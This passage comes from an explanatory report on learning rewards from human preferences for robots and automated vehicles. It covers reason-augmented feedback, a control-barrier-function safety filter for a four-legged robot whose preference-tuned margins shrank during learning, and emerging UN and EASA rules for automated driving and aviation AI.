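A more recent approach is to ask raters for their reasons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a rater who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The rater's reason, "because it picks up the large box", shows that size matters rather than colour, which the labels alone can't reveal. The researchers use a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the reward network's internal representation. They then train the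 network so that the part of the reward along this direction accounts for the rater's choice.

On simulated robot arms, the resulting rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those from other methods when conditions changed, for example when the researchers swapped the colours. Policies for new tasks performed up to twice as well. However, the method relies on raters knowing their own reasons, and they don't always know them.

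### Hard limits around the controller

None of these checks can guarantee that a learned reward is free of faults. A filter can also block dangerous commands, as on the X-62A, so that the learned preferences are used only to choose between safe ones. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues built such a filter for a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles (*Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, 2021).

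The filter uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Here h is the gap to the obstacle, adjusted for the direction the robot is facing. The basic rule is:

rate of change of h ≥ −alpha × h

If alpha is 0.5 and the gap is 1 metre, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. At 20 centimetres the limit is 0.1, and at zero the robot can't get any closer. Twenty times a second, the software replaces the command proposed by the robot's ordinary controller with the closest one that obeys the rule. Three more settings add margins, one for the robot not following commands exactly and two for errors in the measured positions of obstacles.

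When the researchers set the position-error margins from worst-case estimates, the simulated robot stayed safe but made no progress. So they had a user choose the four settings by comparing runs and labelling each one safe or unsafe. These labels were much like the separate safety labels for driving. After 30 simulated rounds, 7 indoor rounds and 3 rounds on grass, each with three runs, the robot walked between the obstacles to the user's satisfaction.

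This is less strict than it sounds, because the user's preferences determined the safety margins. Cosner and colleagues report "minor safety violations" during learning in simulation. For one of the position-error settings, the worst-case estimate was 0.485, but the search only allowed values up to 0.05, which excluded the cautious value. The margins also shrank as learning went on. With the settings chosen in simulation, a robot walking straight at an obstacle at 0.3 metres per second has to start slowing down when h is 0.47 metres, but with the final outdoor settings it can wait until h is 0.16 metres.

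For a car or an aircraft, engineers would do better to set the margins from measured errors first, then let raters judge only what remains. Other researchers write the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when, such as stopping at a line until a crossing is clear. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) and *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025), which covers robotics and Formula 1, take this approach.

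A barrier function only works if engineers can define danger in advance and know how large the sensor and control errors can be, and if a safe command always exists. The robot sometimes had no command that obeyed the rule. The researchers counted those cases as unsafe and capped its speed. A walking robot can usually stop, but a jet in a steep dive can't, so its barrier function h would have to include the height needed to pull out. The researchers left obstacles that move or otherwise change over time for future work, so the method does not yet cover most traffic.

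### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their tests, including simulations, are credible. They must also show that the automated system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and they must keep monitoring it in use. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month later, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027.

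Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, explains that the rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules do not set one score that every vehicle must reach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests as the required kinds of validation.

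Neither UN News nor GlobalAutoRegs mentions agreement with expert raters as required evidence. A manufacturer could presumably include it in a safety case, for instance to support the claim that a car drives like a competent human, but it would be weak evidence about crashes. Even if experts approved 1,000 drives and none ended in a crash, the true rate could be as high as one crash in 330 drives, at 95% confidence. Experts who judge replays can also miss faults that don't show on the screen.

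Aviation rules for learned software are less advanced. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares for AI that assists people and AI that works alongside them. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning will follow. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

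Most of the flight controllers in the earlier sections were trained by reinforcement learning, which the first proposal does not cover. Fitting a reward to preference labels is supervised learning, but the aircraft usually carries only the policy, not the reward function. The jet controller from Bristol is an exception because its planner uses the reward tree during flight.

Reports on the EASA proposal do not mention agreement with expert raters either. The development of ACAS X suggests that such judgements can help developers choose between designs. Its developers used experts' preferences in this way, but relied on simulated encounters and flight tests for evidence that the system worked.
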